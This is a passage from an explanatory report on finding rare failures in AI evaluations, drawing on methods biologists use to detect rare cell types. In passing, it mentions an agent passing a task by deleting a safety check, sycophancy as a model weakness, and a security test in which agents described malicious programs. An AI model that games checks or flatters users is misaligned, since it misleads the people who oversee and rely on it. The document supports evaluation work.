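### From one ability to a profile

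Hofmann and colleagues also fitted a single ability across all six benchmarks, which hid a known weakness in one model. During training, Amber-6.7B got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its estimated ability still rose because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

A natural remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. In multidimensional IRT, each item has weights for how much it depends on each ability, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains. Researchers can decide in advance what the abilities are. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives each model one ability per subject domain. *Beyond Scores* (2026) starts with a table of the abilities each item requires and estimates a detailed profile that can predict results on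 new items. An ability missing from the table cannot appear in the profile, just as a cell type missing from a signature matrix cannot appear among the estimated shares.

Researchers can also use the data to estimate the number of abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applied IRT to a planning benchmark and found evidence for two distinct planning abilities. However, when Hofmann and colleagues allowed two to five abilities per benchmark, the fit did not consistently improve.

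Pass-or-fail grades limit how much detail any of these methods can recover. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) therefore also models which wrong option a language model picks in a multiple-choice test. This can separate a lack of knowledge from a habit such as favouring answers in a certain position, a difference that pass-or-fail grades would not show.

### Factors shared by many models

Factor analysis and matrix factorisation summarise a large table with a few underlying patterns, or factors. In a table of models and benchmarks,

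score ≈ benchmark average + the sum over factors of (model's amount of the factor × benchmark's weight on it).

This resembles b = Sp, but the software estimates both the amounts and the weights from the data. The factors also describe differences between whole models, while deconvolution describes groups of cells within one sample.

A single factor usually explains most of the variance in benchmark scores, because the scores are correlated. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of economic benchmarks.

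Smaller factors can still be informative. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second pattern, of borderline statistical significance, in which models do well on agentic tasks but poorly on vision and mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which often have this profile.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed item-level results from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Models with a chat template, a format for conversations, scored higher on the factor for following instructions but lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. They suggest that training models to follow instructions may slightly impair this reasoning, although the data are observational. They also show that two models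 can have identical scores on every benchmark but different factor profiles.

### Can a factor represent a rare failure?

The trade-off in *AI Cartography* was visible because it affected many models. A failure confined to a few items or one model is much harder for these methods to represent. For example, a response matrix might cover 100 models and 1,000 items, with every model passing each item 90% of the time, except that some models always fail ten particular items. An analyst subtracts each item's average and looks for patterns in what remains. If a pattern's size is the sum of its squared values, chance alone would produce a pattern with a size of about 156.

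| Models that always fail the ten items | Size of the resulting pattern | What the analysis makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 8 | Noise |
| 50 of 100 | 202 | A factor |
| 100 of 100 | 0 | Ten difficult items |

A failure in half the models is large enough to count as a factor. A failure in one model is far too small, and a failure common to all the models disappears when the analyst subtracts the averages. Analysts often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those in random data. *One Capability or Many?* and the study of 156 models both used it and kept a single factor. This method protects against false patterns but also discards real ones that affect too few models or items.

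Predictions of missing scores have the same limit. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest from each model's average, each benchmark's average and two factors. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs of models whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points.

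That is accurate enough to help a developer decide which tests to run. But a slice with 1% of a benchmark's items can move the total by at most one point, well within the typical error. BenchPress also uses only benchmark totals, so it could not locate the slice. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a predicted score, unlike an actual run of the benchmark, cannot show where a model fails.

Predictions are also least reliable for unusual models. BenchPress does poorly when no other model in the table has a similar profile. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 11 methods that predict a model's benchmark score from its results on a subset of the items. All of them relied on similarity between models, and they did much worse on models stronger than those used to fit them. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*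 (2026) explains that if a model has not attempted any items from a task, the prediction has to come from its results on other tasks and from other models' results on that task. Neither set of results would show a failure unique to that model and task.

Ordinary IRT also assumes that a rise in ability never lowers the chance of passing an item, because discrimination is positive in the two-parameter equation. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 in mathematics but was reliably worse on 6 of the 100 items. With only one ability per model, the equation would predict improvement on all 100.

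IRT also usually assumes that, among models of equal ability, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. A failure mode breaks this assumption because the items it affects tend to fail together. An analyst can look for links between items in the residuals, much as Ivich and colleagues looked for missing cell types. Hardy and colleagues found links between pairs of items under every structure they tested, and the benchmarks' own labels explained only part of them. Either shared flaws in the models or quirks of the tests could cause such links. The search also works only when many models share a problem, so it would miss one that occurs in a single model.

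The single model's ten failures are still in the response matrix, along with about 99 ordinary failures by the same model. Without a label for the ten items, these ten look like any other failures. An evaluator who has the label will see that the model passed none of the items, which has a one in ten billion probability of happening by chance at a 90% pass rate.

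## How are groups found that nobody has defined in advance?

Deconvolution needs a list of cell types, and regrouping benchmark results needs a label on every item. Neither is available for a group that nobody has noticed yet, such as pulmonary ionocytes before 2018, so researchers look for such groups by clustering. Software groups cells, items or runs that are similar on some set of measurements, and people then work out what the members of each cluster have in common.

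### From a table of cells to a list of cell types

Most single-cell studies follow similar steps. The typical settings below come from two comparisons of rare-cell methods, in *Revealing the Best Strategies for Rare Cell Type Detection* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *REACH* (Jaswanth, Gavin and colleagues, 2026).

1. Filter. Analysts discard barcodes with fewer than 200 detected genes, which often come from empty droplets or broken cells. They also discard cells with a large share of RNA from mitochondria, a sign of damage.
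2. Normalise. Software scales every cell to the same total, usually 10,000 counts, and takes logarithms so that a few very active genes do not dominate.
3. Select genes. Analysts keep the 2,000 or so genes whose expression varies most between cells.
4. Reduce dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces those genes with about 50 combined measurements that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
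5. Build a neighbour graph. Software links each cell to the cells most similar to it, for example the nearest 15.
6. Cluster. An algorithm divides the graph into groups with many links inside them and few between them. A resolution setting controls how finely it divides.
7. Name the clusters. Analysts find the genes that each cluster expresses more strongly than the rest and compare them with known markers.

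Every step can lose a rare cell type. Filtering can remove healthy cells that naturally contain little RNA. Jaswanth and colleagues dropped any gene that appeared in fewer than three cells, which would remove a marker present in only two.

Normalisation magnifies random variation in cells with few counts. When each cell is scaled to 10,000 counts, one molecule becomes 10 in a cell that had 1,000 counts but stays 1 in a cell that had 10,000.

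Gene selection is a particular problem. A common measure of variability is the Fano factor, a gene's variance divided by its mean. Suppose common cells average 10 copies of a gene, rare cells average 50, and counts vary randomly around those averages. If rare cells have a share p, then

Fano factor = 1 + p(1 − p) × 40² / (10 + 40p).

A gene with the same average in every cell would score 1.

| Share of rare cells | Fano factor of their marker gene |
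|---|---|
| 50% | 14.3 |
| 1% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.16 |
| 0.01% | 1.02 |

At 0.1%, many unrelated genes would rank above this one, and the analyst would drop it. *GiniClust* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the same problem in a simulation of a million cells. Once the rare type fell below 0.01%, its marker gene had essentially the same Fano factor as an ordinary gene.

PCA also gives more weight to differences that involve many cells. A group that makes up a share p of the cells, at a distance d from the rest, adds p(1 − p)d² to the total variation. A group of 0.1% at a distance of 10 adds 0.1, less than the 0.25 added when the common cells split into two halves a distance of only 1 apart. *SCA*, which introduces an alternative to PCA, reports finding small populations of immune cells, such as gamma-delta T cells, that existing pipelines missed.

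In the neighbour graph, a very small group has too few cells to fill its members' neighbourhoods. If a sample contains five cells of a type and each cell has 15 neighbours, at least 11 of each cell's neighbours must belong to other types. The clustering algorithm may then merge the five into a larger group. A higher resolution might separate them, but it would also split common types into arbitrary pieces, and the analyst would then have to recognise the real rare type among those pieces.

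Naming a cluster depends on what biologists already know. Analysts may dismiss a small cluster with no familiar markers as damaged cells, or label it as the most similar common type. Montoro and colleagues could name the mouse ionocytes because biologists already knew of similar cells in frogs and fish.

### Algorithms for rare cells

RaceID, an early method for finding rare cells, starts with ordinary clustering, which divides the cells into large clusters. It then models how much each gene's count should vary within a cluster and picks out cells whose counts differ more than the model predicts. These outliers can form small clusters of their own.

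GiniClust changes the gene selection step by using the Gini index, which economists developed to measure income inequality. For each gene, it sorts the cells from lowest to highest expression and plots the running share of total expression. The index is twice the area between that curve and the straight line for perfect equality. If only a share p of cells express a gene, all equally, the index is 1 − p, so it is 0.5 for a gene active in half the cells and 0.999 for one active in a thousandth of them. GiniClust corrects for a bias toward weakly expressed genes, keeps the genes with the highest values, and clusters the cells on those genes alone.

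The method depends on markers that other cells barely express. If rare cells make up 0.1% of the total, the gene with 10 copies in common cells and 50 in rare ones would have an index of only 0.004, ignoring random variation.

Jiang and colleagues tested GiniClust on 1,916 mouse blood-forming cells mixed with 24 stem cells from the mammary gland and 23 from the intestine. Two of GiniClust's five clusters matched the two kinds of stem cell exactly. RaceID produced 22 clusters and mixed the stem cells with other cells. In a simulation with two groups of 1,000 cells and three rare groups of 4, 6 and 10, GiniClust recovered all three rare ones perfectly. RaceID flagged the rare cells as outliers but put them in the wrong clusters.

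*Discovery of rare cells from voluminous single cell expression data* (Jindal, Gupta and Sengupta, 2018) describes FiRE (Finder of Rare Entities), which scores how rare each cell is without clustering the cells first. FiRE uses random rules to give each cell a short code. Similar cells tend to get the same code, so a rare cell shares its code with few others. FiRE repeats this with many sets of random rules and combines the results into a rareness score for each cell. An analyst can then cluster only the high-scoring cells, which keeps common types from dominating the analysis.

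In a set of about 68,000 human blood cells, the 0.25% with the highest FiRE scores all came from the smallest clearly labelled cluster. These were megakaryocytes, which produce platelets and made up 0.3% of the total. FiRE took about 26 seconds on this set, while RaceID took about 79 hours on 5,000 cells. But in a simulation, FiRE detected the rare type poorly when fewer than about 20 genes distinguished it from the common one.

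Jindal and colleagues also re-examined about 20,000 mouse brain cells from an earlier study. FiRE flagged 727 of them, and clustering those cells separately gave 12 groups. The original analysis had hidden three of the groups inside larger clusters. One of the three, with 0.12% of the cells, stayed hidden even after a second round of ordinary clustering. A mouse brain atlas gives some independent support for this group by showing one of its marker genes active in the region the cells came from.

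A newer method, scCAD, divides the cells into many small clusters and merges those that are very similar. It then scores how much each remaining cluster differs from the others, and labels the cells in small, distinct clusters as rare.

### How well do the rare-cell methods work?

As with deconvolution, developers usually report that their own method is best. *Cell neighborhood topology directs rare cell population identification* introduces RareQ and reports that it outperformed seven other methods, including FiRE and scCAD, on simulated data. *Specificity-driven cell-gene graph learning identifies rare cell states* reports an average F1 score of 0.595 for its own method across 18 real datasets, against 0.488 for scCAD and 0.307 for a later version of GiniClust. F1 combines the share of rare cells found with the share of flagged cells that are rare.

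Ye and colleagues compared methods for finding rare cell types, and had none of their own to promote apart from an exploratory one that did badly. They tested the methods on cell types that earlier studies had labelled and that made up less than about 1% of a sample, and found scCAD the most reliable overall. On a set of 440,000 cells, scCAD found more than 94% of the rare cells, and more than 75% of the cells it flagged were rare. GiniClust found nearly all the rare cells, but only 21% of the cells it flagged were rare. On kidney data with cell types below 0.1%, scCAD could not finish because it had to create and merge thousands of tiny clusters.

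Jaswanth and colleagues planted cancer cells from solid tumours among non-cancer cells, at shares from 0.01% to 10%, and asked each method to rank all the cells. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 if every cancer cell ranks above every non-cancer cell. The median score was 0.313 for FiRE, 0.196 for RareQ and 0.130 for scCAD, compared with 0.019 for random ranking. Ranking cells by their amount of RNA expression did about as well as FiRE, at 0.317. A simple model trained on the correct labels scored 1.0. It was tested on data it had already seen, so its score is an upper limit, but it suggests that the methods missed much of the available information.

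scCAD did so much worse here partly because Jaswanth and colleagues counted only cancer cells as correct. If a method flagged a truly rare immune cell, they scored it as an error. An algorithm that looks for unusual cells has no information about which of them the analyst cares about.

Another test mixed colon cancer cells into normal cells from the lining of the colon. When cancer cells made up 0.1% of the sample, nine of the ten methods had a median average precision of 0.009 or less. The exception was scMalignantFinder, which is designed to recognise cancer cells. The test used only one dataset, with about two cancer cells in each sample of 2,000, but its results agree with the deconvolution results, in which resemblance to a common cell type was at least as much of an obstacle as rarity.

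### Slice discovery in image models

In AI evaluation, slice discovery algorithms search a model's results for subsets of items on which it does badly. Much of the early work was on image classifiers. The algorithms usually start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each input so that similar inputs get similar lists. An embedding serves the same purpose as a cell's expression profile, but its individual numbers have no meaning comparable to a gene's expression level.

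*Domino* (2022) uses a network that places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping groups and estimates each group's centre and spread. The fit uses both the images' content and the classifier's errors, so a group tends to contain similar images on which the classifier makes similar mistakes. Because text shares the space, software can also suggest descriptions of a group by finding phrases close to it.

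*Domino* tested this on slices planted in advance and found that both its embeddings and its grouping step outperformed earlier methods. The method needed only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider could use it on a commercial model. *Domino* leaves slices of low strength, where the classifier performs only slightly worse than elsewhere, as a problem for future work.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), participants looked at the images in a slice and proposed what those images had in common. Different people proposed different descriptions of the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the images in the slice, the classifier did not necessarily do badly on all images that fitted it.

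The second problem arises because the algorithm has already selected images that the classifier got wrong. Suppose a slice contains 20 images, of which 18 are errors and 15 show bicycles. A user might conclude that the classifier fails on bicycles. But if the full collection has 300 bicycle images and the classifier gets 270 right, its failure rate on bicycles is only 10%. The cause might be bicycles at night, or something in the background that the user did not notice. A user can test a description by collecting every image that fits it, including those outside the slice, and calculating the failure rate on them.

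### Grouping items by the ability they require

Language models can now write the descriptions themselves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange a benchmark's items into a tree of abilities:

1. A language model reads each item and describes the ability it requires, leaving out the item's specific content.
2. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers.
3. Software divides the items into clusters, divides each cluster again, and continues until every item is on its own.
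4. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions of the groups inside it.

The software looks at the results only after that. Starting from the top, it tests whether the model's accuracy on each group is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. It reports a group as a weakness if all its large enough subgroups are also below the threshold. Otherwise it continues downward. For example, it can report abstract algebra when the model does well on the rest of algebra. It stops at groups below a minimum size.

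EvalTree found that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those that involved analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues also created artificial results with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree recovered these more accurately than two earlier methods in most comparisons.

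They also tested whether the groups were useful for training by generating practice problems aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and training the model on them. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as with the same number of problems aimed at mathematics in general. This is stronger evidence for the groups than plausible names would be, because a group can have a plausible name and still be of no use.

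Finding a group on which a model scores poorly can also reveal a fault in the evaluation. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. EvalTree found a group of requests about sensitive communication on which two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

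EvalTree can find only failures that correspond to the abilities in its tree. For example, if a model makes mistakes whenever a question contains a date in an unusual format, those questions could be scattered across history, finance and medicine. Each group would contain only a few of them, and every group's score might stay above the threshold.

### Grouping by a model's internal features

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) describes each item by the activity inside a language model as it reads the item. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second neural network, breaks this activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Software gives each feature a text label, such as discussions of English football. The researchers call these features concepts.

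An item can activate many concepts to different degrees, so this method does not divide the items into separate groups. With s(c,i) as the average strength of concept c in item i, and g(i) as the item's grade, the model's score on a concept is

score(c) = the sum of g(i) × s(c,i) / the sum of s(c,i).

Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.8 in an item that the model fails and 0.1 in each of two items that it passes. The score is (0.1 + 0.1) / 1.0, or 20%, although the model passed two of the three items.

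Bohacek and colleagues tested the method, which they call Competency Gaps, on five open models. For the main set of ten benchmarks, they report that it recovered weaknesses documented in earlier research, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also found that 314 concepts in the autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten benchmarks. Many concerned the law or how an AI system discusses itself and its instructions. Because no item tests these concepts, the benchmarks' pass rates cannot reveal a weakness on them.

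The method can find only weaknesses that match a concept on the autoencoder's list, and many of those concepts are irrelevant to a given test. For the Llama autoencoder, a language model classified between 4.9% and 34.5% of concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator without access to a model's internal activity can use another model's autoencoder, but the concepts then describe how that other model processes the test items.

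A failure that depends on a combination of concepts may also be hard to see. Suppose 100 items activate a concept for children and 100 activate a concept for doses, all equally strongly, and five items activate both. If a model fails only those five, it scores 95% on each concept but fails every question about a child's dose.

### Grouping failed runs by the mistake

An item's text shows what the model had to do, but models can fail the same item in several ways. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the model's answers. For each failed run, an analyst language model receives the item, any reference answer and, where available, correct answers from other models. It lists the steps or facts that a correct answer needs, checks the failed answer against them, and writes a short label for the first major error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose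 the first error because later ones often follow from it.

A language model then reads the labels in batches and proposes categories, revising them as it reads more. It assigns every error to a category and can divide each category further in the same way. This procedure is called ErrorMap.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied it to 83 models and 35 datasets and published the resulting categories as ErrorAtlas. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and obtained 17 main categories. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by omissions of something the request required. The high rank of omissions surprised them because researchers had written little about this kind of error.

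The categories are broad, and the sampling makes a rare failure mode hard to find. If a mode caused 20 failures, about two would be in the sample, and the language model would probably merge their labels into a larger category. An evaluator with a narrower concern could instead run ErrorMap on every failure from one benchmark.

ErrorAtlas also describes mistakes rather than the requests that trigger them. A user who learns that omissions make up a quarter of a model's errors still does not know which requests lead to omissions or how often. To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator has to go back to the test items and include the runs that passed.

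### Grouping items by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses a response matrix to compare test items, treating two as similar if the same models fail both, even if one is about chemistry and the other about programming. Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 items from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 items that at least one of four advanced models had failed. Saban described each item mainly by its 18 grades, with a small contribution from an embedding of its text, then used software to compress these descriptions and search for dense groups of at least 10 items.

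This gave 25 clusters, and 86.7% of them contained items from more than one benchmark. To test whether the clusters helped with a new model, Saban left out one model at a time, formed clusters from the other 17, and ran the omitted model on a small selection of items from every cluster. With 50 items, the estimated order of the model's weaknesses agreed well with the order from all the items (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Random selection of 50 items gave 0.34, and selection balanced across benchmarks gave 0.64. But at 100 items, balancing across benchmarks did slightly better than sampling from clusters, and at 500 items several other strategies did.

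Some of the clusters may reflect faulty grading. All four advanced models failed 453 of the 500 items from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and 356 of the 500 from MMLU. Strong models usually pass most items on both benchmarks. If a grading error caused these failures, the software would treat the items as similar because every advanced model failed them, and some of the clusters that span several benchmarks would not reflect a common weakness.

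A smaller study of long conversations gave clearer patterns. Saban ran five models on 363 tasks and found six clusters of tasks. The largest contained 162 tasks, mostly with the longest conversations, and all five models failed them. In a cluster of 10 tasks, the GPT and Claude models nearly always failed but DeepSeek-v3.2 did not. Saban treats this pattern as a hypothesis because the cluster is so small. Another cluster contained 21 tasks that only GPT-5.4 failed, apparently because of a fault in the test setup.

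The same approach exposed a grading problem in a security test of agents. For one type of attack, a language model judge marked the attack as successful in 73–100% of runs, depending on the model. The system's records showed that the agents had only described what the malicious program would do and had never sent anything over the network.

Clustering by shared failures can separate items only if the models' results differ, so items that every model fails look identical, whatever the reason. It can also miss small groups. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), which groups items in a similar way, found seven items that GPT models consistently failed while most other models passed. FailureScope requires at least 10 items per cluster, so those seven could not have formed their own.

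### The choice of features decides which groups can appear

Suppose a medical model gives the wrong dose whenever a question states a child's weight in pounds. The four current methods would treat this failure differently:

| Method | What it compares | Where the failure would probably appear |
|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | The ability each item requires | Among other dose calculations, because the descriptions leave out specific content such as the unit |
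| Competency Gaps | Concepts active inside a model as it reads the item | In a low score for pounds, if that concept is on the list and few other items activate it |
| ErrorMap | The first major error in each failed run | Among errors of unit conversion, along with many that have nothing to do with medicine |
| FailureScope | Which models fail the item | In a cluster of its own, if there are enough such items and other models do not fail in the same pattern as on unrelated items |

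Biologists have an advantage here because sequencing measures the same genes in every cell. They still choose which genes to use for clustering, and the choice matters. *CellBRF* replaced only the gene selection step in FiRE and found that FiRE then ranked planted rare cells higher. But the full table still contains the other genes, so an analyst who suspects a poor choice can try again without another experiment. However, a difference that affects only proteins would not appear in an RNA table.

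Evaluators have no standard list of measurements for a run. They could record its topic, length, language, tool calls, mistakes, internal activity or effect on other models' grades, and nobody can list everything that might matter. Saban's results show how much this choice affects the outcome. With the same 1,253 items and the same clustering method, changing the weight of the text relative to the grades gave these results:

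| Weight of the text | Clusters | Clusters that span benchmarks | Items left out of all clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (grades only) | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% |

Saban used a weight of 0.1, even though the silhouette score, the usual measure of how well clusters separate, was higher at 0.3 (0.28 against 0.12). A user who wants to know which skills to train might prefer clusters based on text, while someone comparing models might prefer clusters based on grades. Repeating the search with several kinds of features is the best protection against missing a group.

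Only ErrorMap describes individual runs. The other methods describe items, so they cannot distinguish between two runs on the same item that failed for different reasons. In the study of long conversations, Saban ran each task five times per model but converted the results to a single pass or fail with a 50% cut-off, so a model that failed a task twice in five attempts received a pass.

All four methods also rely on grades to identify failures. Biologists cluster every cell that passes filtering, without first deciding which ones are diseased. An evaluator who examines only low-graded runs will miss those in which an agent reached the right answer by deleting a safety check. To find them, the evaluator would have to describe and cluster the successful runs as well.

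## How many samples does it take to find a rare group?

Clustering can find a group only if the data contain enough of its members. Montoro and colleagues found 26 ionocytes among 7,193 mouse cells, but a sample of 200 cells would probably have contained one or none. Researchers therefore estimate in advance how many cells or runs they need.

### The chance of at least one case

Suppose that a rare failure occurs in a share p of a model's runs, and that an evaluator draws n runs independently. Each run has a probability of 1 − p of being free of the failure, so the probability that all n are free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

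1 − (1 − p)^n.

*The Advancement and Application of the Single-Cell Transcriptome* describes how biologists use the same formula to plan single-cell experiments, where p is the share of a cell type and n is the number of cells.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 runs give only a 63% chance of seeing a failure. For a 95% chance, the evaluator solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

n = log 0.05 / log 0.999 = 2,995 runs, after rounding up.

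A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer, n ≈ 3/p, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) for small p, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. After n runs without a failure, the same rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Zero failures in 3,000 runs is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily requests. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

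### Enough cases to describe the group

One correctly graded failure proves that the failure is possible but gives only a rough idea of how common it is. A single failure in 3,000 runs is consistent with any rate from about 0.001% to 0.19%. Fifty failures in 50,000 runs narrow the range to 0.07–0.13%.

The evaluator also needs several cases to work out what they have in common. If a model fails 10% of requests for ordinary reasons, 3,000 runs contain about 300 ordinary failures and about three of the rare kind, and nothing marks those three as related. A clustering method that needs at least ten members per group would not detect them as a group.

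The table gives the approximate number of independent runs or cells for a 95% chance of collecting a minimum number from the group:

| Share of the group | At least 1 | At least 10 | At least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,600 | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15,700 | 62,200 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 157,000 | 622,000 |

At a share of 0.1%, 50,000 runs contain 50 cases on average, but nearly half of such samples would contain fewer.

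Biologists set the minimum number of cells before they sequence. *Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* gives the example of a mixture of about ten cell types, with the rarest making up 3% of the cells. Sequencing about 2,200 cells gives a 90% chance of capturing at least 50 of the rarest type. The calculation is cautious because it treats the more common types as equally rare.

A review, *Statistical Power Analysis for Designing Bulk, Single-Cell, and Spatial Transcriptomics Experiments*, lists two tools for such calculations, howmanycells and SCOPIT. *SCOPIT* handles several rare types at once. The researcher enters the number of rare types (k), their approximate share, the minimum number of cells from each (c) and a target probability. The software then finds the smallest sample for which

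P(N1 ≥ c, N2 ≥ c, …, Nk ≥ c) ≥ target,

where N1 is the number of cells of the first rare type in the sample, and so on. Several rare types take more cells than one, because the sample could fall short on any of them. By the same reasoning, 2,995 runs give a 95% chance of at least one case of a single 0.1% failure mode, but a 95% chance of catching all of ten such modes takes about 5,300.

The number of cells needed grows quickly as types get rarer. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* used SCOPIT to check whether 4.2 million cells were enough to capture at least 81 cells from each of 19 types, each with a share of 0.0024%. A sample of that size contains about 101 cells of each type on average.

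All these figures are minimums. *Simulating multiple faceted variability in single cell RNA sequencing* points out that a counting formula doesn't account for whether software can tell the group apart once its cells are in the sample. That depends on technical noise, biological differences between the groups and the clustering algorithm.

### Enrichment and how to correct for it

Enrichment can avoid the waste of collecting 62,200 runs to obtain 50 useful ones. Shaffer and colleagues enriched their melanoma sample by sorting cells on the marker EGFR. An evaluator can do something similar by writing or generating items of a suspected kind, such as questions about children's doses. In adversarial testing, people or software search directly for inputs that make a model fail.

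Enrichment depends on a good marker. Sorting cells for high EGFR misses primed cells that have little of it, and a set of dosing questions misses failures unrelated to doses.

Enrichment also changes the failure rate in the sample. To recover the natural rate, the evaluator gives each run a weight:

weight = probability of drawing the item in natural use / probability of drawing it in the test

natural rate ≈ (1 / n) × the sum of the weights of the failed runs.

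Suppose that long conversations make up 1% of a model's use but half of a test with 2,000 items. The model fails 50 of the 1,000 long conversations and 2 of the 1,000 other items, a raw failure rate of 2.6%. Each long conversation has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each other item has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The estimated natural rate is

(50 × 0.02 + 2 × 1.98) / 2,000 = 0.248%.

The test gives a fairly precise estimate of the failure rate for long conversations, 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The overall estimate is much less precise, because most of it comes from two failures among the other items. If the evaluator had tested only long conversations, weighting the results could not have revealed the failure rate for the other 99% of use.

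An evaluator who does not know the natural share of long conversations cannot calculate the weights. The same test results would imply an overall rate of 0.20% if long conversations made up 0.1% of use, and 0.68% if they made up 10%.

Xu and Wu's study of model upgrades used enrichment with unknown weights, because they chose benchmarks on which the models' results varied from run to run. They warn that the shares of items that changed on these benchmarks are not rates for ordinary workloads.

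Adversarial searches usually lack weights too. If software rewrites a request until the model fails, nobody knows how likely the search was to produce that request, or how likely a real user is to send it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that such searches can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input. A search can still yield a rate if the evaluator can compute how likely both the search and a real user are to produce any given input, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) demonstrated with an adapted attack algorithm.

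### Repeating an item or adding a new one

An overall failure rate of 0.1% can mean that every item fails once in a thousand runs, or that one item in a thousand fails every time. Distinguishing between the two requires running each item repeatedly, as with the sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5.2.

The difference also affects the sample size needed. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 items ten times each, or 3,000 runs in total. If every item fails once in a thousand runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 95%. If one item in a thousand always fails, repeating the items does not help, and the chance that the 300 include such an item is only 26%.

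Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formula. With M items drawn at random from a workload and N runs of each, the average pass rate has

variance = τ² / M + v / (N × M).

Here τ² is the variance of the items' true pass rates, and v is the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over all items, where ρ is an item's true pass rate. v measures how much results vary between runs of the same item. Adding items reduces both terms, but repeating runs of the same items reduces only the second.

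Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the average. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks wrongly reduced the standard error to 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

Repeated runs are the right way to measure a model's reliability on a particular item, but a few runs are not enough to establish that it is highly reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them in all, some or none of its runs. An agent that solves a task in all five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45% on that task, at 95% confidence. After 50 successes in 50 runs, the upper limit is about 6%.

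Even with 50 runs per item, Xu and Wu could detect only large changes. They required a 20-point change, so they would have missed a rise in an item's failure rate from zero to 2%, or about one failure in 50 runs.

### How consistent are agents from run to run?

Two measures describe an agent's results over repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with a true pass rate of ρ,

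pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

pass^k = ρ^k.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks, using three open models with two sets of tools. They ran every task ten times in each configuration. The lowest and highest scores from a single pass through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied when the models were set to choose the most likely output at every step.

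One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, passed 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, those figures would be 88% and 0.5%. If it always solved the same tasks, both would be 34.4%. The agent therefore solved some tasks reliably, consistently failed others and had mixed results on the rest.

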